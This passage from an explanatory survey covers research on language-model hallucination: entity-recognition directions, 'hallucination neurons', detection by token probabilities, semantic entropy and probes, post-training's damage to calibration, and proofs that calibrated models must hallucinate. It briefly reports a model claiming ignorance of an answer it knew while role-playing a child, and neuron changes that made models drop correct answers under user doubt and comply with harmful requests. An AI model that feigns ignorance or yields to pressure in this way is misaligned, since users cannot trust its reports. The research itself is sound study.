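A model can also claim ignorance when it knows the answer. In another case from Anthropic, a model told to act as a preschool student was asked for the square root of 27 and replied that this sounded like a maths problem for grown-ups. Playing a child had strengthened an "I don't know" feature, although the model answered correctly without the instructions.

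These are detailed studies of a few prompts. The account of familiar names comes from asking one model short questions about named people. The researchers chose to present cases in which their method revealed something, and they write that it failed to give a satisfactory explanation in many others.

### Steering a model towards refusal or invention

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already tested a similar idea on many more names. They used three small open models, the 2-billion-weight and 9-billion-weight versions of Gemma 2 and the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had each Gemma model predict facts about them. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they left out the rest.

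They then used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a model's internal vector into a small number of active components from a large set. For each component, they calculated how often it was active on the last token of known and unknown names, and took the difference:

s = f(known) − f(unknown)

A component that was active on 80% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.75. The researchers calculated the reverse difference to find components that respond to unknown names. The highest-scoring components of both kinds were in the middle layers, and they distinguished known from unknown names for all four types of entity. In the smaller Gemma model, a component for known names was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and one for unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The components for unknown names were also more active on the titles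 of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

Each component corresponds to a direction in the space of the model's vectors. To see whether that direction affects the output, the researchers steered the model by adding a multiple of the direction d to its vector x:

x(new) = x + αd

In a test of the chat version of the smaller Gemma model on 100 questions about unknown entities, adding the "unknown" direction made the model decline almost every question. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, although in one example it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist. The larger Gemma model and Llama showed similar but weaker effects.

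The near-total refusal may not reflect how the model normally behaves, because α was so large that the added vector was about twice as long as the model's own. In a second experiment, which provides better evidence, the researchers changed the weights so that no part of the network could write along the "unknown" direction. The model then declined far fewer questions about unknown entities, which suggests that it relies on this direction when it declines without steering.

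The directions also affected recall. Attention heads that extract facts gave more weight to known names than to unknown ones. When the researchers added the "unknown" direction to a known name, the heads gave that name less weight. So recall works differently for a name that the model does not recognise, which is direct evidence that the computation is not always the same.

Ferrando and colleagues found these directions in the base model, yet the directions also changed how often the chat model declined to answer. Apparently, the model learned to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names during pretraining, and post-training then connected this distinction to refusals. This supports Kalai and colleagues' view that developers can prevent some of a base model's errors in the finished assistant.

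But the experiments sorted names, and a hallucination is usually about a particular fact. A model can recognise a film without knowing who wrote the screenplay. The sorting was also rough, because a model can guess two facts about an unfamiliar city correctly or miss the tested facts about a familiar one. The researchers also asked the smaller Gemma model whether it was sure that it knew an entity. It leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones, and adding the directions shifted its answers only modestly.

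### Are there hallucination neurons?

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, claimed to find the source of hallucinations in a tiny number of neurons, the individual units inside the MLPs. They studied six open models with 4 billion to 70 billion weights. For each model, they collected 1,000 trivia questions that it answered correctly in all ten attempts and 1,000 that it answered wrongly in all ten without ever declining. They then measured how much each neuron contributed while the model was producing the words of the answer:

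contribution of neuron j = ‖h(j)‖ / ‖h‖

Here h is the MLP's output vector, h(j) is neuron j's contribution to it, and the bars stand for length. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise wrong answers from these contributions, with a penalty that pushed it to use few neurons.

The classifier needed only 0.001% to 0.035% of a model's neurons, depending on the model. It was right on 70–84% of new trivia answers, compared with 56–68% for classifiers that used the same number of random neurons. It also did well on questions about invented things for most of the models. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, where it was right 43.1% of the time, compared with 50.6% for the classifier that used random neurons.

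Gao and colleagues tested what the neurons do by multiplying their activity by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, the models generally became more likely to accept a false premise (for instance, that cats have feathers), follow misleading text in the prompt, abandon a correct answer when the user doubted it, and comply with harmful requests. They conclude that these neurons encode a general tendency to comply, and that a model hallucinates because it complies with the request for an answer.

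That is a plausible explanation, but none of the four tests measured how often the models answered ordinary factual questions falsely from memory. The test with misleading text, for example, measured whether a model follows a document in its prompt. The effects were also uneven. As the factor rose, Gemma 3 4B first became more likely to give in to a doubtful user and then less likely. Gao and colleagues write that simply turning the neurons up or down does not control hallucinations effectively.

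Their evidence about the neurons' origin agrees with that of Ferrando and colleagues. Classifiers trained on the finished assistants also detected wrong answers from the base models better than chance, and post-training had changed the neurons' weights relatively little. The signal therefore exists before post-training, though this does not prove that pretraining must always produce false answers.

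In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (September 2026), Cavus, Sabu and colleagues repeated the work on Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, and confirmed that a few neurons can predict errors. Given one wrong and one right answer from Gemma, their classifier would rate the wrong one as more likely to be a hallucination about 81% of the time on trivia, 97% on biomedical questions and 63% on questions people had typed into a search engine, compared with 50% by chance.

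Switching the neurons off had a much smaller effect. Gemma's accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, and MedGemma's accuracy on biomedical questions fell from 48.6% to 47.7%. Both drops were statistically significant, and Cavus and colleagues report that switching off random neurons in the same layers did not reproduce them. But if these neurons were mainly a source of false answers, switching them off should not make a model less accurate.

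Part of the drop could be correct answers that turned into refusals, because the scoring counted a refusal as a wrong answer. However, doubling the neurons' activity also lowered accuracy, by 0.6 points for Gemma and 1.9 for MedGemma. This would fit a simpler explanation, that any change to these neurons disturbs the model a little. Cavus and colleagues did not test whether the models' other abilities suffered, and they call this the most important next step.

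They also found that the selected neurons were not special. Across the three sets of questions, the classifiers for Gemma picked 22 neurons, and the activity of 19 of them closely tracked that of neurons the classifiers had left out. When the researchers resampled the training data and repeated the selection, they got a noticeably different group each time. The trivia and biomedical sets had four neurons in common, far more than chance would produce, but no neuron appeared in all three sets. The selected neurons seem to be a few of many that carry similar information, and they can be useful to a classifier without causing what it detects.

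Cavus and colleagues' replication switched off only nine neurons, chosen with stricter labels, whereas Gao and colleagues' selection rate for Gemma 3 4B implies about 35. Switching off more neurons might have a larger effect. For now, there is good evidence that these neurons predict false answers, but only weak evidence that they cause false answers to factual questions.

### A signal that the answer may not reflect

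A model may answer a question even when its internal vectors indicate that the question is unanswerable. A post on the forum LessWrong, *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, reports that a simple classifier using vectors from layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B could distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, with an average accuracy of 97.4% across the two types. The model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions.

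As with Gekhman and colleagues' classifier, the model may have no way to use the same information. Some unanswerable questions are also not about missing facts. But the post cites Basu and colleagues (2026), who found a similar gap in Qwen 2.5 7B, which did not reliably use what it encoded internally to correct its answers. Both models are small and date from 2024, and newer ones may connect the signal to their answers more closely. Where the gap exists, post-training may prevent some false answers without adding new facts to the weights.

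## Can a wrong answer be told from a right one before it is checked?

A signal inside the network would be most useful if it could flag a doubtful answer before anyone looks the fact up. Researchers have looked for one in word probabilities, the model's rating of its own answer, the agreement among repeated answers, and the network's internal vectors. They usually score a method by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that it gives a randomly chosen right answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

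AUROC measures ranking, not calibration. If a model gave every right answer a probability of 99% and every wrong answer 97%, it would be badly overconfident, but a cut-off at 98% would separate the two perfectly. Overconfident probabilities can therefore be useful to someone who has checked enough answers to know where to set the cut-off.

### The probability of the words

The network computes token probabilities anyway, so this signal costs nothing extra. To turn the probabilities of T tokens into one number, researchers often take their geometric mean:

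p̄ = exp((1/T) Σ ln p(t))

Suppose an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 90%, 90% and 30%. Their geometric mean is about 62%, which hides the low probability of the third token, which might be the one that gives the year. The lowest probability is a clearer warning. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in free-form answers to trivia questions from the chat versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Averaging the network's raw scores over the whole reply gave an AUROC of 0.60 for Mistral and 0.66 for Llama. Taking the lowest score from only the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut, gave 0.75 and 0.79.

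*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) found that early models such as T5, BART and GPT-2 were poorly calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they gave their answers did not closely match how often those answers were right. Larger base models are much better calibrated because of their pretraining. But a model can also divide its probability among several wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", so each wording can get a low probability even when only the phrasing is uncertain.

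*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) estimates whether an answer is false from that answer alone, by combining the average and peak uncertainty over its tokens. Across eight question sets and ten models, the method's performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of methods that sample many answers.

### The model's verdict on its own answer

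One can also ask the model whether its answer is right. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic did this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, using base models of up to 52 billion weights. They sampled an answer, then gave the model the question and the answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. They called the probability the model assigned to "(A)" P(True).

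Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed close to 50% for typical answers. A model is worse at evaluating its own answers than someone else's, perhaps because it only produces answers to which it already assigns a high probability. The results improved when the researchers added examples and showed the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were then far more likely to be right than the model's answers in general, and the difference grew with model size.

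Kadavath and colleagues also tried to predict success from the question alone. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, measured the share that were right, and trained the model with an extra output to predict that share. They called the prediction P(IK), for "I know". Its AUROC on new trivia questions was 0.864. The prediction also rose when the prompt included a document useful for answering the question.

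P(True) has done less well in later comparisons. In the trivia test by Orgad and colleagues, its best AUROC was 0.74 for Mistral and 0.73 for Llama, slightly worse for both models than using the lowest token score in the answer.

### Ten answers to one question

When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, the disagreement showed that at least two were wrong. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Oxford turned this idea into a measure in *Nature* in 2024, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Their method samples ten answers to a question and sorts them by meaning. A second language model compares pairs of answers, and two answers go into the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. The program then calculates how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

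SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

In the simplest version, p(c) is the share of answers in group c. The full version also uses the probabilities of the answers, but the simplest version performs about as well and can be used when only a model's text is available.

Suppose someone asks where a minor poet was born. Six of the ten answers mean Florence, though one reads "Florence", another "He was born in Florence" and a third "Florence, in Italy". Three answers mean Siena and one means Pisa. The semantic entropy is then

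SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

The result would be 0 if all ten answers meant Florence, and ln 10, or about 2.30, if they named ten different cities. A program that compared exact wordings instead of meanings could also get 2.30 for ten answers that all named Florence in different words. A developer picks a cut-off and makes the system abstain when the result is above it.

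Farquhar and colleagues tested six chat models, with 7 billion to 70 billion weights, on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a classifier that used the model's final internal vector. The grouping is sometimes wrong. For a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998, and the method treated this as disagreement.

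Sampling ten answers also takes about ten times as much computation as sampling one. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a simple classifier to estimate semantic entropy from the model's internal vectors without resampling.

### Classifiers that use the internal vectors

A classifier of this kind, usually called a probe, can also predict directly whether an answer is right. Researchers collect many answers, mark each one right or wrong, and save the network's vector h at a chosen layer and token. They then fit a set of weights w and a constant b so that

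p = σ(w·h + b)

is high for one kind of answer and low for the other. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

How well a probe can tell right answers from wrong ones depends greatly on which token it reads. Orgad and colleagues found a fairly strong signal at the end of the question, before the model had started its reply. On trivia, a probe there had an AUROC of 0.76 for Mistral and 0.77 for Llama. The signal weakened as the reply began and was strongest at the tokens that state the answer, where the AUROC was 0.85 for Mistral and 0.83 for Llama. Earlier work had mostly used the last token of the reply or the prompt, so it underestimated how much information about correctness the model's vectors contain.

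These tests used questions with one short answer. In a long answer, invented details appear next to true ones, so a single score for the whole text is of little use. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as the model produces them. To get training data, they had models write detailed answers on topics such as biographies and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each detail and labelled it as supported or not.

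On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a simple probe detected invented details with an AUROC of 0.87. Training that also adjusted the model slightly raised this to 0.90, while a version of semantic entropy for long text scored 0.71. When Obeso and colleagues set the better probe to wrongly flag 10% of the genuine details, it caught about 70% of the invented ones. In a text with 80 genuine details and 20 invented ones, it would catch 14 of the invented details, miss 6, and wrongly flag 8 genuine ones.

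The labels contain errors too, so these scores are approximate. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling procedure caught 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

### Probes that fail on new kinds of question

Semantic entropy needs no marked examples, but how well a probe works depends on the questions it was trained on. Kadavath and colleagues had already found this with P(IK). When trained on trivia alone, it had an AUROC of only 0.606 on LAMBADA, a story-completion test. Adding stories, arithmetic and programming to the training raised that to 0.853.

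Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most scored above 0.5, but token scores alone did about as well in most cases. The probes did better mainly when the training and test tasks needed similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. The researchers conclude that models have several separate signals of correctness, rather than the single general one that earlier work had claimed.

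How well a probe works on new kinds of text may depend partly on the variety of its training data. The probes for invented names also detected wrong solutions to mathematics problems, with an AUROC of about 0.88 for both Llama models when training could adjust the model as well as the probe. Their training data covered many subjects and included both long and short answers. In a separate experiment, probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long text than probes trained on long text. Probes trained on long text scored less than 0.05 lower on short answers than probes trained on short answers. A developer who trains a probe on quiz questions may therefore overestimate how well it will work on the answers people request.

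### Errors that are confident and repeated

Agreement among samples can't expose an error that a model has stored consistently. Semantic entropy depends only on how the model spreads its probability over different meanings, not on which meaning is true. Suppose a model gives 97% to the right answer to one question and 97% to a wrong answer to another. In both cases, ten samples will all agree about 74% of the time (0.97 to the power of 10), and the semantic entropy calculated from those samples will be zero. A thousand samples would measure the 97% more precisely but wouldn't show which answer is false. When the University of Oxford (2024) announced the method, Farquhar said that it would not catch consistent mistakes.

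A model might confidently repeat the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains, but it can also be confidently wrong about something it usually gets right. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected trivia questions that a model had answered correctly in all six attempts, then asked them again after a short preamble. One preamble was about a child who wanted help with a school project, and another was about two students taking a test in which a guess was better than no answer. On the questions the model now got wrong, the researchers measured its certainty by the probability of the first answer token, the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy.

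For each measure, Simhi and colleagues chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still fell on the confident side. The same confident errors recurred more often than chance would predict. With Mistral on trivia, the sets of confident errors under the two preambles overlapped by 28%, compared with about 5% for random sets of errors of the same size. They also compared three ways of deciding when to abstain, and the one based on the variety of sampled answers missed the most errors.

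The preambles were meant to make the models err, so 10–40% is not an estimate for ordinary conversations. It is also a share of errors, not of all answers. But the experiment shows that a model can be confidently wrong even when its weights contain the right answer.

Internal vectors are also less useful for detecting repeated errors. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. They then trained probes to recognise each pattern from the vectors of a single answer. The AUROC was 0.84–0.90 for questions that drew more than ten different answers, but only 0.59–0.67 for questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. Repeated errors thus look much more like ordinary recall than scattered guesses do, which fits the earlier finding that networks distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones.

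### Whether post-training damages the signals

Most people use models that have been through post-training, and several studies from 2026 suggest that post-training makes a model's confidence less reliable. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their chat versions on about 22,000 factual questions, counting the wrong answers to which a model gave a mean token probability of at least 95%. The base models each produced 38 to 104 of these confident errors, and the chat versions each produced 560 to 2,061, or 10 to 35 times as many.

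The chat versions also gave more right answers with high confidence, so the multiples alone exaggerate the damage from post-training. A fairer measure is the share of answers above 95% confidence that were wrong. By the paper's counts, this share was 3–4% for the base models and 11–26% for the chat versions.

Part of the increase came from the chat format. When given the same plain prompts as the base models, the chat versions made fewer confident errors, but still 4 to 14 times as many as the base models. The exact multiples are uncertain, because the paper gives a 35-fold increase for Qwen3-8B in its main comparison and a 10-fold increase in this one.

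Huang and colleagues then sampled ten new answers to each question on which a chat model had made a confident error. In 68.4% of cases, the model repeated the false answer. They report that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 for the base models and 0.51, hardly better than chance, for the chat versions.

That last result cannot hold for chat models in general, because Farquhar and colleagues got 0.790 with chat models, and Obeso and colleagues got 0.91 for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on trivia. The most likely explanation is that Huang and colleagues looked at answers that were already confident, where the samples nearly always agree. Semantic entropy still catches many of a chat model's errors, but it is nearly useless for detecting confident errors, which users are most likely to trust.

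Other studies mostly agree that post-training harms calibration, but they agree less about how much. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that chat models were worse calibrated than base models regardless of prompt format. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that chat models are more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own rather than the user's. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) found that post-training worsened many measures of uncertainty on multiple-choice questions but improved some on open-ended ones.

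Some of the calibration lost in chat training can be recovered. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that a chat model's probabilities were far too extreme, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected them on three tests. *BaseCal* (2026) proposes running a chat model's answer through its base model and using the base model's probabilities, which are better calibrated.

Developers could also change the training. In a common form of post-training, a model learns from pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable than the other, and the training keeps rewarding a wider gap, however wide it already is. Huang and colleagues capped the gap, which cut confident errors by up to 35% compared with the uncapped method in a long training run on Mistral 7B. After a single pass through the data, the largest reduction in any model was 11%.

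All five pairs of models in *The Alignment Paradox* had between 7 billion and 14 billion weights. Probes require access to internal vectors, so outside researchers cannot repeat these tests on the leading commercial models.

### How much of the difference the model itself can use

The evidence suggests that a model contains a good deal of information about whether it is recalling or guessing, and much less about whether what it recalls is true. Some of the information about recalling or guessing is also unavailable to the model when it answers. The program that runs the model can record token probabilities and draw ten samples, but an ordinary prompt includes neither. A probe, such as Gekhman and colleagues' classifier, has to be added to the model. Of the signals tested here, only P(True) comes from the model's own reply to a question about its answer, and it was among the weaker ones.

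Some of what probes detect is not self-knowledge. When Obeso and colleagues used probes trained on one model to check text that other models had written, the AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the first model's own text. A probe can therefore work without access to how the other model produced a claim, either by comparing the claim with what its own model has learned or by recognising the sort of detail that models tend to invent. Kadavath and colleagues found that two equally capable models trained on different text were each only somewhat better at predicting their own success than the other's, so P(IK) must partly measure how hard a question is for any model.

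A developer can make the system abstain by stopping its reply whenever a probe's score passes a threshold. Obeso and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with Llama 3.3 70B, which normally attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. The remaining answers were more accurate, but reducing false answers meaningfully also removed about half of the correct ones. The researchers also noticed, in a few examples, that some models became more likely to admit uncertainty after being trained to detect invented claims. This is weak evidence that post-training could help a model use the signal better.

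A model's internal vectors may contain little that could help detect or correct a confident error. Huang and colleagues converted Mistral 7B's internal vectors into rankings of possible tokens, layer by layer, and found that confident wrong answers formed in the last layers in the same way as confident right ones. The correct token ranked first in only about 4% of the wrong cases, and below 50th in more than a third of them. Probes on the intermediate vectors did not find the correct answer either. Gekhman and colleagues had found that, for some questions, a model encodes the right answer internally but gives a wrong one. In most of these confident errors, however, no right answer seems to be recoverable from the model, so correcting them would require an outside source or further training.

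## Why does training on true text alone still lead to false statements?

If a developer could remove every false sentence from a model's training text, the model would no longer learn the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains, but it would probably still make up people's birthdays. Adam Tauman Kalai and Santosh Vempala gave a mathematical reason for this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, and in 2025 they extended it with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang. Both versions rely on a statistical method for estimating how much is missing from a sample.

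### How much a sample has missed

A program might pick ten sentences at random from a large collection, each giving someone's birthday. Four might be about Albert Einstein, three about Marie Curie, and one each about a baker, a nurse and a plumber. Statisticians use the term "missing mass" for the probability that the next sentence will be about someone outside the sample.

Alan Turing found a simple way to estimate this, even though the sample contains nothing about the missing people. I. J. Good published the method in 1953. The estimate is the share of the sample made up of items that appear exactly once, which Kalai and colleagues call the singleton rate. Three of the ten sentences are about someone who appears only once, so the estimate is 30%.

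To see why this works, we can take out one sentence at a time and check whether the other nine mention the same person. They do for the seven sentences about Einstein and Curie, but not for the ones about the baker, the nurse and the plumber, so in three cases out of ten the removed sentence is about someone new.

The singleton rate is a share of sentences, not people. Three of the five people (60%) appear only once, but they account for 30% of the sentences, so the rate is 30%.

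Ten sentences are too few for a reliable estimate. For N random examples, Kalai and colleagues use a known guarantee, which holds with a probability of at least 1 − γ:

|missing mass − singleton rate| ≤ 1/N + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/N)

With 100 million examples and γ = 1%, the two differ by at most 0.06 percentage points.

### From missing facts to invented ones

Kalai and Vempala studied a simplified model that writes without a prompt. Each training document contains at most one fact, and every fact is true. One of their examples is a post about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard trained on such posts can usefully suggest "sandwich" after "tuna". But if a model writes new posts like these, nearly all of them will be false, because the possible lunches far outnumber the ones people actually ate.

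The argument requires the model to be calibrated on whole statements, not just on single tokens. This means that if we group statements by the probability the model gives them, the total probability it gives each group matches that group's share of the source that the training text came from. A model that only repeated its training sentences would not be calibrated. In the birthday example, it would give zero probability to statements about people outside the sample, although about 30% of the source's sentences are about them.

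A calibrated model therefore has to give roughly 30% of its probability, or more, to statements outside its training text. It cannot tell which of these are true, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. Under the paper's conditions, the following holds with 99% probability for n training documents:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

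The last two terms are tiny when there is a lot of text and falsehoods vastly outnumber facts. If half of all posts about lunch describe a meal that no other post mentions, a calibrated model would get about half of the lunch posts it writes wrong.

The bound applies separately to each type of fact. Most book and article titles appear on several web pages, so their singleton rate should be low, and the bound gives little reason to expect invented references. Models have often invented them anyway, and Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause. Collecting more text may not lower the singleton rate, because in many kinds of data the share of items that appear only once stays constant as the dataset grows.

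### How any language model can check statements

The original argument does not cover questions or the reply "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues added both in 2025 by comparing the task of generating valid statements with the task of recognising them. *Nature* published this version in 2026.

Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, with sizes |V| and |E|. The source produces each statement x with probability p(x), which is zero for every error because the training text is all true. The model produces x with probability q(x). The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to E.

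Now consider a test based on coin flips. On heads, the examiner takes a statement from the source. On tails, the examiner picks an error at random, with every error equally likely. A classifier has to decide whether each statement is valid. Any language model can serve as the classifier by using a simple rule: accept the statement if q(x) is above 1/|E|, and otherwise reject it. The share of statements it misjudges is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". The theorem is

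err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is |q(A) − p(A)|, where A is the set of all statements above the cut-off, q(A) is the total probability that the model gives to A, and p(A) is the total that the source gives to it.

In the proof, the classifier can make two kinds of mistake, one of which is accepting an error. Each error comes up in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model generates each accepted error with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as high. Accepted errors therefore add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

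The classifier may also reject a valid statement. Suppose the source produces rejected statements with total probability r. They add r/2 to err_iiv, because only half of the test comes from the source. The model produces rejected statements with total probability within δ of r. Valid statements account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, since there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least r − δ − |V|/|E|, is the probability of errors. Adding the two cases gives the theorem.

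The theorem must also hold for models that never err, such as the following two, which avoid errors by being badly calibrated. In notes from the MIT lecture, Kalai and colleagues check the theorem against a model that always outputs "I don't know". Its classifier rejects every other valid statement, so err_iiv is high, but δ is close to 1 and offsets it. The second model only repeats the ten birthday sentences. Assuming a missing mass of 30%, its classifier rejects 30% of what the source produces, so err_iiv is 15%. The model gives all its probability to A and the source gives A only 70%, so δ is 30%, twice err_iiv.

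### Why pretraining makes δ small

Pretraining adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln q(x) over text from the source. Suppose a model gives 80% of its probability to A, while the source gives it 70%. One could multiply the model's probability for every statement in A by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities so that they still add up to 100%. The loss, apart from a constant, is then

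L(s) = ln(0.2 + 0.8s) − 0.7 ln s

At s = 1, which leaves the model unchanged, the slope of the loss is 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1. Kalai and colleagues show that the size of this slope always equals δ. A positive slope means a slightly smaller s would lower the loss. The loss is lowest at s ≈ 0.58, where the model gives A a probability of 70%. If the network can make this adjustment, training should push δ close to zero.

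A small δ is a weak requirement, since a model that gave every plausible statement the same probability would have a δ of zero without having learned anything. The argument also doesn't depend on generating text one token at a time, because any probability distribution over documents can be written as a series of next-token probabilities. The tendency to err comes from fitting the distribution of the text.

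There is some evidence that real base models are calibrated. On a multiple-choice exam, the probabilities from GPT-4's base model closely matched how often its answers were right, and reinforcement learning made the match worse. But Kalai and Vempala point out that this is a different kind of calibration from the one in their theorem. The probabilities a model gives to four answer letters don't show how it spreads probability over all the statements it might generate. An auditor with access to the training text could estimate δ directly by comparing the share of that text that lies above the cut-off with the share of the model's output that does.

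### Spelling, counting and birthdays

The theorem lets researchers explain a model's errors by asking why a classifier would fail. Spelling follows patterns that a network can learn from examples, so a good classifier can reject "Greatings" even if it has never seen that misspelling. Its error rate, err_iiv, is therefore low, and base models rarely misspell words.

Counting letters also follows a rule, but a network that receives tokens instead of letters is poorly suited to learning it. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this kind of failure with a trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from only the previous two. The model must complete two sentences that both stop at "completely out of", one about a woman, which should end with "her mind", and one about a man, which should end with "his mind". Since the last two words are the same, the model gives "her mind" the same probability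 both times, and averaged over the two sentences it must be wrong at least half the time. A design that uses more of the sentence would help, but more training text would not.

Birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn, so even an ideal network could not work out a date missing from its training text. Each additional person adds another independent fact to learn. The theorem therefore predicts that a base model will often get birthdays wrong even if it spells almost perfectly.

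### A worked example with birthdays

To get a number, Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of the answers to other questions. "I don't know" also counts as valid. If the training text never answers a question, we can treat the right answer as chosen after training without changing the mathematics. Nothing the model has learned can then help its classifier tell the right answer from a wrong one, so on average it does no better than a coin flip. This makes err_iiv at least about half the missing mass, and doubling that lower bound gives roughly the singleton rate.

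The full result, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question, and N is the number of training examples. The 2 in the second term counts the two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". Suppose the singleton rate is 20%, there are 364 wrong dates for each person, N is 100 million and δ is zero. Then

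err ≥ 0.2000 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 ≈ 0.180

Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can do almost this well:

err ≤ sr − sr/(|E| + 1) + 13/√N ≈ 0.2000 − 0.0005 + 0.0013 ≈ 0.201

The best error rate that a calibrated model can achieve is therefore between about 18% and 20%. The constants are the same in the 2025 preprint and in the *Nature* supplement, where Kalai and colleagues give the full proof. The 35 and the 13 are rounded up from about 34.2 and 12.5, which makes almost no difference here. The number of examples matters more:

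| Training examples | Lowest possible error rate for a calibrated model | Highest error rate of the ideal learner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

The right-hand column applies only to an ideal learner, which memorises every answer in its training text and guesses at random when the text has none. Real models forget much of their training text, so their error rates can be far above 20%, as BLOOM-176B's results on rare trivia showed.

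The ideal learner in this result gets every singleton right. It makes errors only about people whose birthdays it never encountered, and the singletons are used only to help estimate how often the source mentions such people. The 20% is an illustration, as Kalai and colleagues did not measure the singleton rate of birthdays in any model's training text.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not remove these errors. A calibrated model abstains on each question about as often as its training text does, and people who write about someone's birthday, in an obituary for example, usually know the date.

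### How much depends on the assumptions

The result is stronger because it assumes that all training text is true. If a model must err even under this condition, it should err more when some of the text is false, and Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates with real data. The original framework counts a statement as a fact only if the source could have produced it, as Das and Srivastava (2026) explain in *Innovation*. If the source is Wikipedia, a true statement that appears nowhere in Wikipedia counts as a hallucination.

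A more serious restriction is the assumption that the model can't infer one fact from another. Kalai and Vempala require that all unseen statements be equally likely to be true, or at least that none be much more likely than average. They concede that a model would hallucinate less about people who eat the same lunch every day. Many real facts are partly predictable. A poet with an Italian name is more likely to come from Florence than from Tokyo, so a model that has never encountered the poet can still guess the birthplace better than chance. The 18% applies to birthdays because they are almost impossible to predict from a name.

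The bound is useful only if the question also has many wrong answers. A yes-or-no question has one wrong answer, so |E| is 1, the term 2/|E| is 2, and the bound is below zero. With a singleton rate of 20%, the bound can be above zero only if there are more than ten wrong answers.

The theorem also assumes that users ask about the same things, in the same proportions, as the training text. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and say that error rates may be even higher when it fails. That is plausible if people ask about obscure relatives, but the rate could be lower if they ask mainly about celebrities. If only 5% of their questions concerned people whose birthdays are missing from the training text, the ideal learner would be wrong at most 5% of the time, even with a singleton rate of 20%.

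### Why giving up calibration is not enough

Making a model less calibrated increases δ and weakens the bound, but Das and Srivastava show that this prevents errors only if the model also stops giving probability to statements outside the training text. They call giving any probability to such statements "innovation". A calibrated model must innovate if the sample has missed anything. They prove that a model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated.

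The proof still assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Suppose there are a billion unseen statements and at most a million are true. Each then has at most a 0.1% chance of being true, so if the model gives any of them some probability, there is at least a 99.9% chance that it can produce a falsehood. By a similar argument, if the model gives 10% of its probability to unseen statements, there is a 95% chance that at least 9.8% of its output is false.

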